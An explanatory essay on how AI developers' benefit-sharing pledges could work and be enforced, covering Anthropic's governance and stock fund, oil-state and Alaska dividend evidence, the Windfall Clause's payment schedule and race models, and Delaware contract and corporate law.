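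Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and they can renew their own one-year terms without limit. The public has no part in either decision. Kevin Frazier, the law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

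A majority of seats also gives less power when some are empty. One of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei, as chief executive, would normally have decided the matter.

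Mowshowitz concludes from the public filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This presumably works in part through the employees' Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Employees who leave for a rival lose that stock. If enough founders leave, the Class F share lapses, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and doubts that it is one for AI safety. Power at Anthropic can therefore move between founders, staff and trustees without the public gaining any.

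### What happened to people paid from oil

People have lived on a share of someone else's wealth before, most often where a government owned the oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences.

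Ross tested three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely, which weakens the demand for representation. It can also afford more soldiers and police. And its people may get rich without moving into the educated, specialized jobs that have helped people elsewhere organize. The first explanation matters most for a benefit-sharing pledge because, on that account, generosity is one way rulers avoid sharing power.

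In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. They argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark confuses the effect of oil with the effects of their other differences. Instead, they followed individual countries over time, some from as far back as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. In general, the countries did not, and some results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

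Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period hid a change. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalized the industry and began collecting the profit themselves. Andersen and Ross found that from about that time, oil did make it harder for authoritarian countries to become democratic. If they are right, the danger comes from rulers who own the source of wealth and no longer need taxpayers. The evidence covers only a few decades and a small number of large producers, and it doesn't show that oil destroys an established democracy. Norway, for example, had strong institutions before it found oil and kept them afterward.

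Saudi Arabia shows how such payments can rise and fall. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, its king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the government ended a cost-of-living allowance and tripled its sales tax to 15%. Democracies cut benefits too, but Saudi citizens could not vote their government out in response.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income. For more than thirty years, residents received roughly the amount set by a formula in state law. In 2016, with oil revenue down, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each recipient got $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

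State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the formula could not commit the state's money on its own, so the legislature had to appropriate the dividend each year and the governor could veto it like other spending. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising full dividends and repayment of the missing money, but the legislature would not pay for all of it. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

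This is weaker evidence for control than it may seem, because Alaskans had votes and lost half the dividend anyway. Votes let them fight over the money, but other voters could reasonably want to spend it on schools. The fund itself did better than the dividend, because politicians cannot spend its principal without persuading voters to amend the state constitution.

Votes have protected American pensions well. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no property right in future Social Security payments, so Congress may reduce them. Legally, retirees are in much the same position as Alaskans, and most of them no longer work. Yet Congress has mostly left their benefits alone, most likely because they vote in large numbers.

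Alaska also has a program that gave people both money and control. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 settled Native land claims with about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, most of which went to new corporations. Alaska Natives became the shareholders, typically with 100 shares each. They elect the directors, and a governor cannot veto their dividends. The law restricts the sale of the shares, so an outsider cannot simply buy the votes. Some corporations nearly failed in the 1980s, and others became among the largest businesses in the state.

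### When nobody needs your work

Oil-rich rulers still need some workers, and advanced AI might remove even that need. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because they benefit from it. A state that educates its citizens gets more tax revenue, and an employer that treats its staff well gets better work. Once AI does the work more cheaply, that incentive fades, and powerful institutions may neglect ordinary people as some oil states have.

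A payment does not restore that incentive, because the payer gets nothing back from the recipient. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions, so that people remain useful and hard to ignore. They also want technical protection against catastrophes, partly because fear of catastrophe is a common reason for putting AI under the control of a few.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of the problem, arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve human needs partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need customers and staff, and governments need taxpayers and people willing to carry out their orders. Some regimes have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds. As AI takes over these roles one by one, people lose influence even if nobody plans to take it from them.

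On this account, ordinary votes might not be enough either. Wealthy companies could lobby for rules that favor them, and a government that collected most of its revenue from AI firms would have reasons to listen. Elections would continue, but officials would have less reason to do what voters want. If that is right, a few non-voting shares offer poor protection, and voting shares may not offer much more.

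Both works extrapolate from AI that can replace nearly all human labor, and neither can show how quickly institutions would change. Pensioners give good reason to doubt the argument, because they keep a large income for decades though nobody needs their work, at least while courts and elections function. The argument is strongest where courts and elections were already weak, and neither protects a company's internal promises unless its lawyers write that protection in.

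### Sharing assets early

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* (2025), Anthropic researcher Saffron Huang and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue for "predistribution", which means spreading ownership, skills and opportunities before the gains from AI arrive. They prefer this to relying on governments or companies to hand out profits later.

Promises are easier to get while developers still depend on other people. Today they need permits for data centers, staff with scarce skills and a public that will tolerate what they build. A company with all the revenue and computing power it could want would have less reason to make concessions. Promises are also easier to get while nobody knows who will succeed, because an owner who thinks the company may be worthless in ten years expects to give up less by parting with 5% of it than one who already has the profits.

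Nonvoting shares are safer than a promised payment, provided that they belong to someone outside the company, because they give their owner legal rights. The owner of a nonvoting Class N share has a right to the same dividend as the owner of a Class A share, if Anthropic ever pays one, and can sue if the company treats the two differently. The owner can also sell the share, while a person waiting for a future donation can neither sue nor sell.

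Anthropic's plan meets only part of this standard. It sets the stock aside before most of the hoped-for profits exist, but Anthropic has not yet transferred it to anyone else. A charity or public body that received shares tomorrow would be much better protected than one that expects a grant from the fund in 2035.

Giving people assets early has its own problems, and Russia's privatization is the usual example. From 1992 the government issued each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little or entrusted them to investment funds that failed, while managers and well-connected buyers built up large holdings. People who need money this month will sell an asset that won't pay off for years. A ban on sales would prevent that, as it has for Alaska Native shareholders, but it would also stop people from selling shares when they need to pay the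 rent.

An early stake may also be in the wrong company. Someone who accepted stock in one AI developer in 2026 would gain nothing from a boom led by its competitors. A fund that held shares in many companies would reduce this risk, but no single developer can create such a fund through its own pledge.

### The case against spreading control

Anthropic's defenders could accept all this and still want its founders to keep their votes. Safety is probably their best reason. Suppose the directors hold back a profitable model because they think it is dangerous. Anthropic says its status as a public benefit corporation gives directors "legal latitude" to make such choices, but this mainly protects them in court. Shareholders who wanted the money could still vote them out. Employees and investors can also apply pressure without votes, as OpenAI's did when they forced it to take back Sam Altman in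 2023.

This is a good argument for protecting safety decisions from people who would profit from haste, but a weaker one for giving that protection to the founders. Each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price, and would still have $4 billion in stock after giving away 80%. They also run a company that, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. The trustees have no shares, so they have a better claim to be disinterested.

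Spreading votes widely may also leave control with whoever bothers to vote. In 2009 Facebook began letting its users vote on changes to its policies, and the result would bind the company if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 the company proposed to end these votes. About 670,000 people voted the following month, most of them against the proposal, but with a billion users Facebook needed some 300 million votes for the result to be binding, so it went ahead. The threshold looks almost designed to be missed, but turnout well below 1% also suggests that most users did not want to vote on its policies. Individual investors in American companies similarly cast only around 30% of their votes, which gives large investment firms more influence than their holdings alone would.

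Control can be shared without going to everyone. German law has long required many companies to give employees seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended this requirement for some newly formed companies. They found that firms with worker directors invested more in equipment and buildings and were no less profitable, and that worker directors had little or no effect on wages. Workers held only a third of the seats, so the study does not show what a worker majority would do. A minority of outsiders can evidently sit on a board without paralyzing it, but their seats do not necessarily bring them more money.

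Guardians of a company's mission who hold no large ownership stake can lose to a determined owner. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 that board moved to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) recounts that Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept the sales going, and later fired the brand's chief executive and spun off its ice cream division. The board still had real effects, since Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value in the months after the boycotts began. But Unilever could sell what the board was guarding, so a public veto over an AI developer would have to keep applying to the models and computers if the company sold them.

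Many people would also rather have money than a share of control. One vote among millions will almost never change a decision, while $1,000 pays for food or a car repair, and it would be condescending to tell a poor family that it should want a vote at a shareholders' meeting. Stock prices suggest that investors put little value on such votes too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has some shares with one vote and others with none, and for years the two have traded at nearly the same price. Its founders hold a majority of the votes through a third class of shares, so other investors see little reason to pay extra for votes that can't change the outcome.

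Those prices are for single votes, which change nothing on their own. A block of votes large enough to replace the directors is worth much more, and buyers regularly pay a premium for control of a whole company. If people sold their say individually, each might accept a small sum because one vote is useless alone, and together they would sell control for far less than it is worth. A public body that bargained for all of them could ask for a higher price or refuse to sell.

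## Calculating what a pledge would pay: the Windfall Clause

Anthropic's fund holds a fixed number of shares, so what it can give depends on the share price. Under the Windfall Clause, AI firms would bind themselves to donate part of any enormous profits, and a formula would set the amount.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Windfall Clause*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Bostrom imagined that a firm would keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above it with all of humanity. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms should adopt it, but thought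 it promising enough to investigate.

### The schedule of payments

O’Keefe and colleagues compare a firm's yearly profit, before income tax, with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold could go out of date, since a trillion dollars of profit would be astonishing today but might be ordinary in an economy ten times larger. Adjusting for the size of the economy is one of their six goals for a schedule:

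- Outsiders can easily check what a firm owes.
- The amount depends on the size of the world economy.
- The payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that AI causes.
- Firms start with small payments before they reach windfall profits, which tests the system and shows that they intend to comply.
- A firm that earns more always keeps more.
- Firms that sign can still compete with firms that don't.

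Some of these goals conflict, because larger payments do more good but make it harder for a firm to compete. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the following schedule as an illustration. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

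Suppose a firm's profits equal 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of profits above that. The total is 0.009% plus 0.2%, or 0.209% of GWP, which is about a tenth of the firm's profits.

In a second example, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect GWP to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion. This would pay for a great deal of medicine or schooling in poor countries, but it could not replace many people's wages. If the world then has about 10 billion people, an equal division would give each of them only $49 a year.

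The share of total profit that a firm gives away rises slowly at first:

| Profit (% of GWP) | Amount owed (% of GWP) | Share of the firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 0.809% | 16.2% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 6.809% | 34.0% |

The payments also depend on how many firms share the profits. A single firm with profits of 9% of GWP would owe 1.609% of GWP. If ten firms earned 0.9% each, they would owe 0.08% in total, about a twentieth as much. This difference makes sense if the worry is that one company will become too rich, but a worker who has lost a job to AI needs help just as much in either case.

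### What the promise costs a firm today

A firm deciding whether to sign has to weigh a payment it will probably never make. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that in 2019 a firm has a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion in their example by 2060, and will otherwise owe nothing. If it succeeds, it pays $488.12 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. They discount these payments at 10% a year because the firm can invest its money until each payment is due. On these assumptions, they calculate that the promise costs the firm $649.34 million in 2019.

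They reach this figure by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which is the same as multiplying by about 0.909. The difference seems trivial, but it compounds over 41 years or more:

- Multiplying by 0.9 gives $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $64.9 billion. A 1% chance of owing that is worth $649 million.
- Dividing by 1.1 gives $488.12 billion × (1/1.1)⁴¹ ÷ (1 − 1/1.1), or about $108 billion. A 1% chance of owing that is worth about $1.08 billion.

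O'Keefe and colleagues compare their estimate with the giving of the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015. Gilead gave about $414 million in 2010 dollars, so they conclude that the clause would cost about 60% more than the most generous corporate philanthropy. With the usual discounting, it would cost $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times what Gilead gave. But these comparisons set one year of Gilead's giving against the clause's cost over all future years. Spread out at the same 10% rate, $1.08 billion is about $108 million a year, which many large companies could afford.

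The pledge's cost is low mainly because O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a windfall is unlikely and many years away. If the chance of a windfall were 10%, the pledge would cost ten times as much, and each year sooner that the payments came would add another tenth to the cost.

### Who would owe money in 2026

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. Under the schedule, a firm would start paying once its profits passed $120 billion and would reach the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm above the first threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output.

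The AI boom has since pushed at least one technology company over the threshold. NVIDIA (2026), which designs the chips that many AI developers use, reported $50.4 billion of pre-tax profit for the three months to January 25, 2026. In August it reported another $141.4 billion for the next six months, and in November it reported $77.5 billion of operating profit for the quarter after that. The total is about $269 billion, or 0.22% of GWP. NVIDIA would owe 1% of the $149 billion above the threshold, or about $1.5 billion. The exact size of the world economy hardly matters, because NVIDIA would be in the 1% bracket at any GWP between $27 trillion and $269 trillion.

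About $29 billion of NVIDIA's total profit came from gains on shares it holds in other companies. A real contract would have to specify whether such gains count. Without them, the payment would fall to $1.2 billion. NVIDIA's operating profit more than doubled over the past year. If its total profit doubled twice, it would reach about $1.1 trillion, just short of the 20% bracket.

Anthropic, by contrast, would owe nothing. Even if all $16.3 billion of its revenue in the first half of 2026 had been profit, a full year at that pace would come to about $33 billion, little more than a quarter of the first threshold. A developer that made a loss would also owe nothing. AI developers spend much of their money on chips and computing, so for now their suppliers can make large profits from AI before the developers do.

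Anthropic's pledge is more generous than the schedule at any level of profit a company has yet reached. Under the schedule, a firm would owe less than 5% of its profits until they exceeded about 1.3% of gross world product, or $1.5 trillion a year. Comparing a pledge of stock with a share of yearly profits is rough, but it shows how extreme profits must be before a firm would owe much under the clause.

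### Power without profit

A developer can become powerful long before it becomes profitable. A company that spends all its revenue on salaries and rented computers reports no profit, but that spending may put it ahead of its rivals. It might also keep its best model for its own research instead of selling access, so the model would bring in no money while the company's lead grew. In both cases the company would decide what to build and what risks to take, and it would owe the public nothing under the clause.

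O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on a company's market value, which they call "especially promising". Market value can rise years before profits do, and a company that tried to hold it down would upset its shareholders. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its public offering, so a schedule based on market value could already have applied to it. They point out, however, that a firm might have to pay in a year when it made no profit. It could pay in new shares instead of cash, another variation they suggest.

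A better trigger would make the payments come sooner, but it would not change who has control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their whole proposal. They recommend that any shares a firm donates be nonvoting, partly to avoid legal problems, and they leave the question of who should control advanced AI to others.

### Why a firm might sign early

The case for signing depends largely on timing. The firm might not have to pay for decades, if ever, but it would start to benefit as soon as it signed. Customers might think better of it, governments might treat it less harshly, and researchers who care about the effects of their work might prefer to join it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Other differences between the companies probably explain some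 of this surprisingly large gap.

The promise might not appear in a company's accounts. A commenter on the *FHI Report*, a summary of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, had asked accountants about the $649 million. The accountants thought international accounting rules would probably treat it as a remote possibility, which a company does not have to disclose.

The goodwill a firm gains by signing has drawbacks as well as benefits for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss "moral licensing", in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterward, and they mention the worry that signing could also give a firm political cover. They reply that many worthwhile policies carry this risk. That is reasonable, but a firm that signs could have political cover for forty years and never pay anything.

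A firm that expected a windfall soon would have the least reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues use this point to reassure firms that signing won't make them look like they are about to make enormous profits. But it also means the firms most willing to sign may be the least likely to pay.

Investors might avoid firms that sign. In the same comments, Larks, a forum member who had worked as an equity analyst, gave the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. A 25% corporate tax and a 50% donation would reduce the return to 5%, and most investors would put their money elsewhere. The example uses the clause's top rate, which applies only to profits above 10% of GWP. A 20% donation would leave a return of 11%, still a large reduction. Cullen O'Keefe, the report's lead author, agreed that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

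One solution would be to exempt new investors' profits from the clause. Larks replied that three startup founders could sign the clause and then raise money from so many exempt investors that the clause covered only about 1% of the company. O'Keefe later favored having the firm issue a special class of shares when it signs. These shares would be nearly worthless at first, and a trust would hold them for the eventual recipients.

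### Could a clause make the race safer?

Developers who compete to build a powerful system first may cut corners on safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used a mathematical model to study whether sharing the winnings would reduce this pressure, building on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that model, each firm has a capability, which determines how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". Enmity is 0 if a firm doesn't mind losing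 and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the other firm could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to its lead divided by enmity, which is 0.4 and leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level the other firm gains nothing by overtaking, because its expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or accepts defeat.

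Now suppose both firms have promised to donate half the prize if they win. Bova and colleagues use "donation enmity", *d*, for how firms feel about the causes that receive the money. It is 0 if a donation is as good as winning and keeping the money, and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. If the winner donates a share *t* of the prize, enmity in effect falls to

*e*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

With *t* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. Losing is less painful because half the prize goes to causes the loser also likes. The leader can now choose a safety level of 0.72 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 28%. Although the leader gives away half the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65 because a disaster is much less likely.

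Firms join if they expect to do better when everyone signs than when nobody does. In the paper's main example, two firms sign before they know who is ahead. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is about 23%. If the winner must donate the entire prize, neither firm has a reason to cut corners, and the chance falls to zero. Both firms gain from such a clause as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. With five firms and everything else the same, the formulas give a 45% chance of disaster without a clause, and firms would accept donation enmity up to about 0.67 because they have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous.

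Agreement is often easier once the firms know who is ahead. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the winner would have to donate only about 65% of the prize to make full safety possible. Bova and colleagues conclude that early signatories would rarely want to abandon the clause later, though the leader might want to weaken it. A leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe has no safety reason to sign.

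These results depend on much larger donations than the 2020 schedule requires. A firm with profits equal to 2% of GWP would donate only about a tenth of them. In the example above, donating a tenth of the prize raises safety from 0.40 to 0.44, which leaves a 56% chance of disaster.

The model also makes some generous assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one holdout, perhaps in another country, could stop it. The model assumes that every firm trusts the winner to pay and that all firms understand the danger in the same way. A real firm that thought disaster very unlikely would see little reason to give up most of its winnings. The model gives good reason to think that sharing the prize can reduce the temptation to cut corners, but it can't show how much a real clause would help.

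### How a clause could make the race worse

Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argued that a clause could intensify the AI race rather than ease it, because the winning firm's chief executive would probably decide where the donations went. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company has 10% of the profits to spend. If a clause takes half the profits, his own share falls to 5% of the original total, but he gains control over how to donate another 50%.

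Many very rich people care more about politics and their favorite causes than about buying more luxuries, so they may find the second arrangement much more attractive, even though the winner couldn't spend the donations on himself. The money would come from the company's other investors, who may include pension funds and ordinary savers. A rival who hated the winner's politics would have even more reason to race.

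This argument challenges Bova and colleagues' assumption that winners and losers feel the same way about the donations. Larks expects the winner to like them and the losers to hate them. If the winner valued donations as much as keeping the money, and the losers disliked them as much as seeing the winner keep it, every payoff would be the same as without a clause, and the race would be no safer. If the losers disliked the donations even more, the race would become more dangerous.

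One reader objected that O'Keefe and colleagues had sketched trusts outside the developer's control. Larks answered that the article was about how firms would probably carry out the idea, and doubted that a board would restrain a chief executive much. Larks suggested that all the firms agree on the recipients in advance, for instance by promising everyone equal cash payments. This would remove most of the problem. Anthropic's fund did not meet that condition in October 2026.

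### Has anyone signed?

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had agreed to one and set up a legally binding trust to carry it out. OpenAI had shown some interest. It helped pay for the 2020 report, in which O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address, and had already adopted its own profit cap.

O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that a firm would find the promise more expensive once it had a clear prospect of a windfall. The leading developers probably have such a prospect already. Suppose one of them has a 10% chance of earning 2% of today's gross world product every year from 2036. If it succeeded, it would owe about $251 billion a year. At a 10% discount rate, the expected cost of signing the clause in 2026 would be about $106 billion, or 1.5 times the value of the stock in Anthropic's fund at the offer price.

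## Testing whether a pledge can be enforced

A company that came to owe $251 billion a year under a Windfall Clause would have good reason to look for a way out. Whether it found one would depend on five questions:

1. What legal form does the promise take?
2. Whom does the company owe?
3. Who can sue if it doesn't pay?
4. Who can change the terms?
5. What can a court order?

The sequence of these questions matters because there is little point in asking what a court could order if nobody can bring the case. The answers below apply to the United States, and particularly to Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated.

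| Form of promise | Whom the company owes | Who can sue | Who can change it | What a court might order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Usually nobody | Investors, if it misled them | The company | Compensation for investors' losses |
| Contract with a charity | The charity | The charity | The company and the charity together | Payment of the money due |
| Term in the company's charter | Stockholders | Stockholders | The board and stockholders, by vote | Compliance with the charter |
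| PBC purpose | Stockholders, in practice | Stockholders with a large enough stake | The board and stockholders, by vote | A properly balanced decision |
| Charitable trust | The charitable purpose | The attorney general, and sometimes others | A court, in narrow circumstances | Return of property, removal of trustees |

### Press statements and contracts

A contract normally requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is whatever each side gives in return for the other's promise. A laid-off programmer who read the news when Anthropic announced its 5% pledge in October 2026 gave the company nothing and agreed to nothing, so he would probably have no claim if it withdrew the pledge. Someone who bought shares because of a deliberately false announcement might sue for securities fraud, but she could recover only her losses on the shares, and shareholders usually gain when a company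 keeps stock it had promised to give away.

A contract with a charity is much stronger. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the charity take on duties, such as publicizing the company's gifts and setting up programs to spend them, so that each side gives something. New York's highest court enforced a similar promise in 1927. Mary Yates Johnston had pledged $5,000 to Allegheny College, payable after her death. She paid $1,000 early and then withdrew her pledge for the rest. The court held that the college had accepted a duty to maintain a memorial fund in her name when it took the $1,000, and that her estate owed the other $4,000.

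American courts can also enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it, even if the promisor received nothing in return. This doctrine is called promissory estoppel. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, gives the example of a donor who promises a university $100,000 in five installments and dies after paying two. The estate must pay the rest because the university relied on the promise by continuing its fund-raising campaign. The *Restatement* does not require proof of reliance for charitable pledges.

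O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a Windfall Clause would bind a firm even as a pure gift. That is probably too confident as a general claim, because a *Restatement* rule is not law in a state until its courts adopt it, and many have not adopted this one. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to his synagogue, which had done little more than put the money in its budget. California and New York also require some action in response to the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up an organization to receive the windfall, or persuading other firms to sign, would meet this requirement. A written contract with real duties on both sides would avoid the question of whether a gift pledge is binding.

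Whether a pledge can be enforced depends as much on who the charity is as on the wording. A company cannot change a contract alone, but it can ask the other party to accept less. A charity whose board the developer appoints might agree to almost any reduction, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company wholly owns, could hardly sue its owner.

### Why directors may promise money away

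Delaware law expressly allows for-profit companies to make donations, and the benefit to the company can be as vague as goodwill. A stockholder might still argue that giving a fortune to strangers violates the directors' duties to the company and its stockholders. But under the business judgment rule, courts generally refuse to second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith and had no personal stake in it.

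Delaware courts also require a gift to be "reasonable", guided by the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10% of a company's annual taxable income. In the leading example, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, stockholders of Occidental Petroleum objected to the company paying for a museum to house the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at between 15% and 17%. The court found the gift "within the range of reasonableness" without deciding which figure was right, and approved a settlement that let the museum go ahead. Delaware's supreme court upheld the decision.

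This helps a generous board, but the judges were reviewing a settlement, so they had to ask whether the stockholders were getting a fair deal given their chances of winning. That test is easier for directors to pass than a full trial. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, no American court has struck down a company's gift in the handful of modern challenges.

Payments under a Windfall Clause could far exceed 10% of the firm's income in a year when it had to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the expected cost at the time the firm makes the promise. Courts treat stock options this way. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million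 company, but in 2005 nobody knew the options would be worth so much.

The comparison suits a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall decades away, but it helps a leading developer less in 2026. If the expected cost of signing is about $106 billion, the directors of an ordinary company would need much stronger evidence that the goodwill was worth the price. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion because they can count the public benefit itself, and approval by well-informed stockholders would make a lawsuit even harder.

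Stockholders also generally have only three years to bring such a claim in Delaware, starting when the firm signs. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a stockholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year ship charter that the company had signed in 1986. He argued that each year of performance was a new wrong, but the court held that any wrong had occurred at signing. A Windfall Clause that went unchallenged for three years would therefore be fairly safe from lawsuits by the firm's own investors.

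Even a stockholder who sued in time and proved a breach of duty might fail to stop the payments, because Delaware courts are reluctant to take contract rights away from an innocent outsider. They made an exception in the 1980s takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon, when they blocked a deal that favored one bidder. O'Keefe and colleagues point to signs that the court did not see that bidder as truly innocent. A court might also doubt the innocence of a charity that the developer had founded and staffed.

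### Ways to avoid paying

A company may still try to escape a valid contract. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways it could do this and offer a response to each, though they admit that others probably remain.

A firm could avoid its pledge by arranging for a related company to earn the profits. One proposed answer is to bind the parent company, count the profits of all its subsidiaries together, and rely on the law against transferring property to cheat creditors. This works well for subsidiaries but less well if a new parent appears later, as Alphabet did above Google in 2015, so the contract should oblige any future parent to sign.

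A breakup would be harder to deal with. Because the rates rise with each firm's profits, a firm that earned 9% of gross world product could cut its bill by about 95% by splitting into ten equal companies and giving their shares to its existing stockholders. To prevent this, the contract would have to add the successors' profits together and divide the bill among them. That might be unfair years later, when the ten companies had different owners and competed with one another.

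A firm could also pay its profits out as dividends before the charity collected. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this would be illegal, because a company must pay dividends from its surplus, roughly what remains after its debts and stated capital, and a binding pledge is a debt. But Delaware law also lets a company without a surplus pay dividends from recent profits, and nothing prevents dividends in the years before a windfall, when payment under the pledge is only a remote possibility. Still, dividends reduce only the cash available to pay the pledge, not the profit on which the amount owed is based, and a firm with a continuing windfall would soon have more cash.

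Salaries and bonuses are a better way to evade the clause, because they do reduce profit. If a few founders owned most of a company, they could take $200 billion as bonuses instead of dividends, and the company would report $200 billion less profit. The contract would need its own definition of profit that limited such deductions.

The third route is to sell the valuable AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would not benefit the firm's stockholders. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds of the profit from it. If the firm keeps the AI, its stockholders get $1 trillion. If it sells for $3 trillion, the sale price counts as profit and they still get $1 trillion. They would get less at any lower price, so directors who accepted one would be failing them.

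That reasoning assumes that the stockholders have no interest in the buyer. If they also own the buyer, the firm can sell it the AI for $1 trillion, and the charity gets $667 billion instead of $2 trillion. The stockholders keep $333 billion from the sale and own a company that underpaid by $2 trillion, so they end up with about $2.3 trillion and have no reason to sue. The charity could sue, and courts do set aside sales at a false price that leave a debtor unable to pay, but the charity would have to prove what a unique AI system was worth.

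An early sale could defeat the clause even at a fair price. A developer with a one-in-thirty chance of building that $3 trillion AI might sell the project for $100 billion to a buyer that hadn't signed. That is below the level at which payments would begin today under the Windfall Clause's sample schedule, so the stockholders would keep all of it, compared with an expected share of about $33 billion if they kept the project. Directors could then argue that their duty to stockholders required the sale. The remedy is to forbid the developer to transfer important models, computers or research to anyone who has not accepted the same promise. Lenders often put comparable restrictions in loan agreements.

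These repairs depend on courts that can make the firm obey. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organizations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, making the firm pay the charity's lawyers, and giving the charity any AI that would help the firm in litigation. These measures would help in an ordinary dispute but would do little against a firm that could ignore a judgment.

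### Who can enforce a purpose

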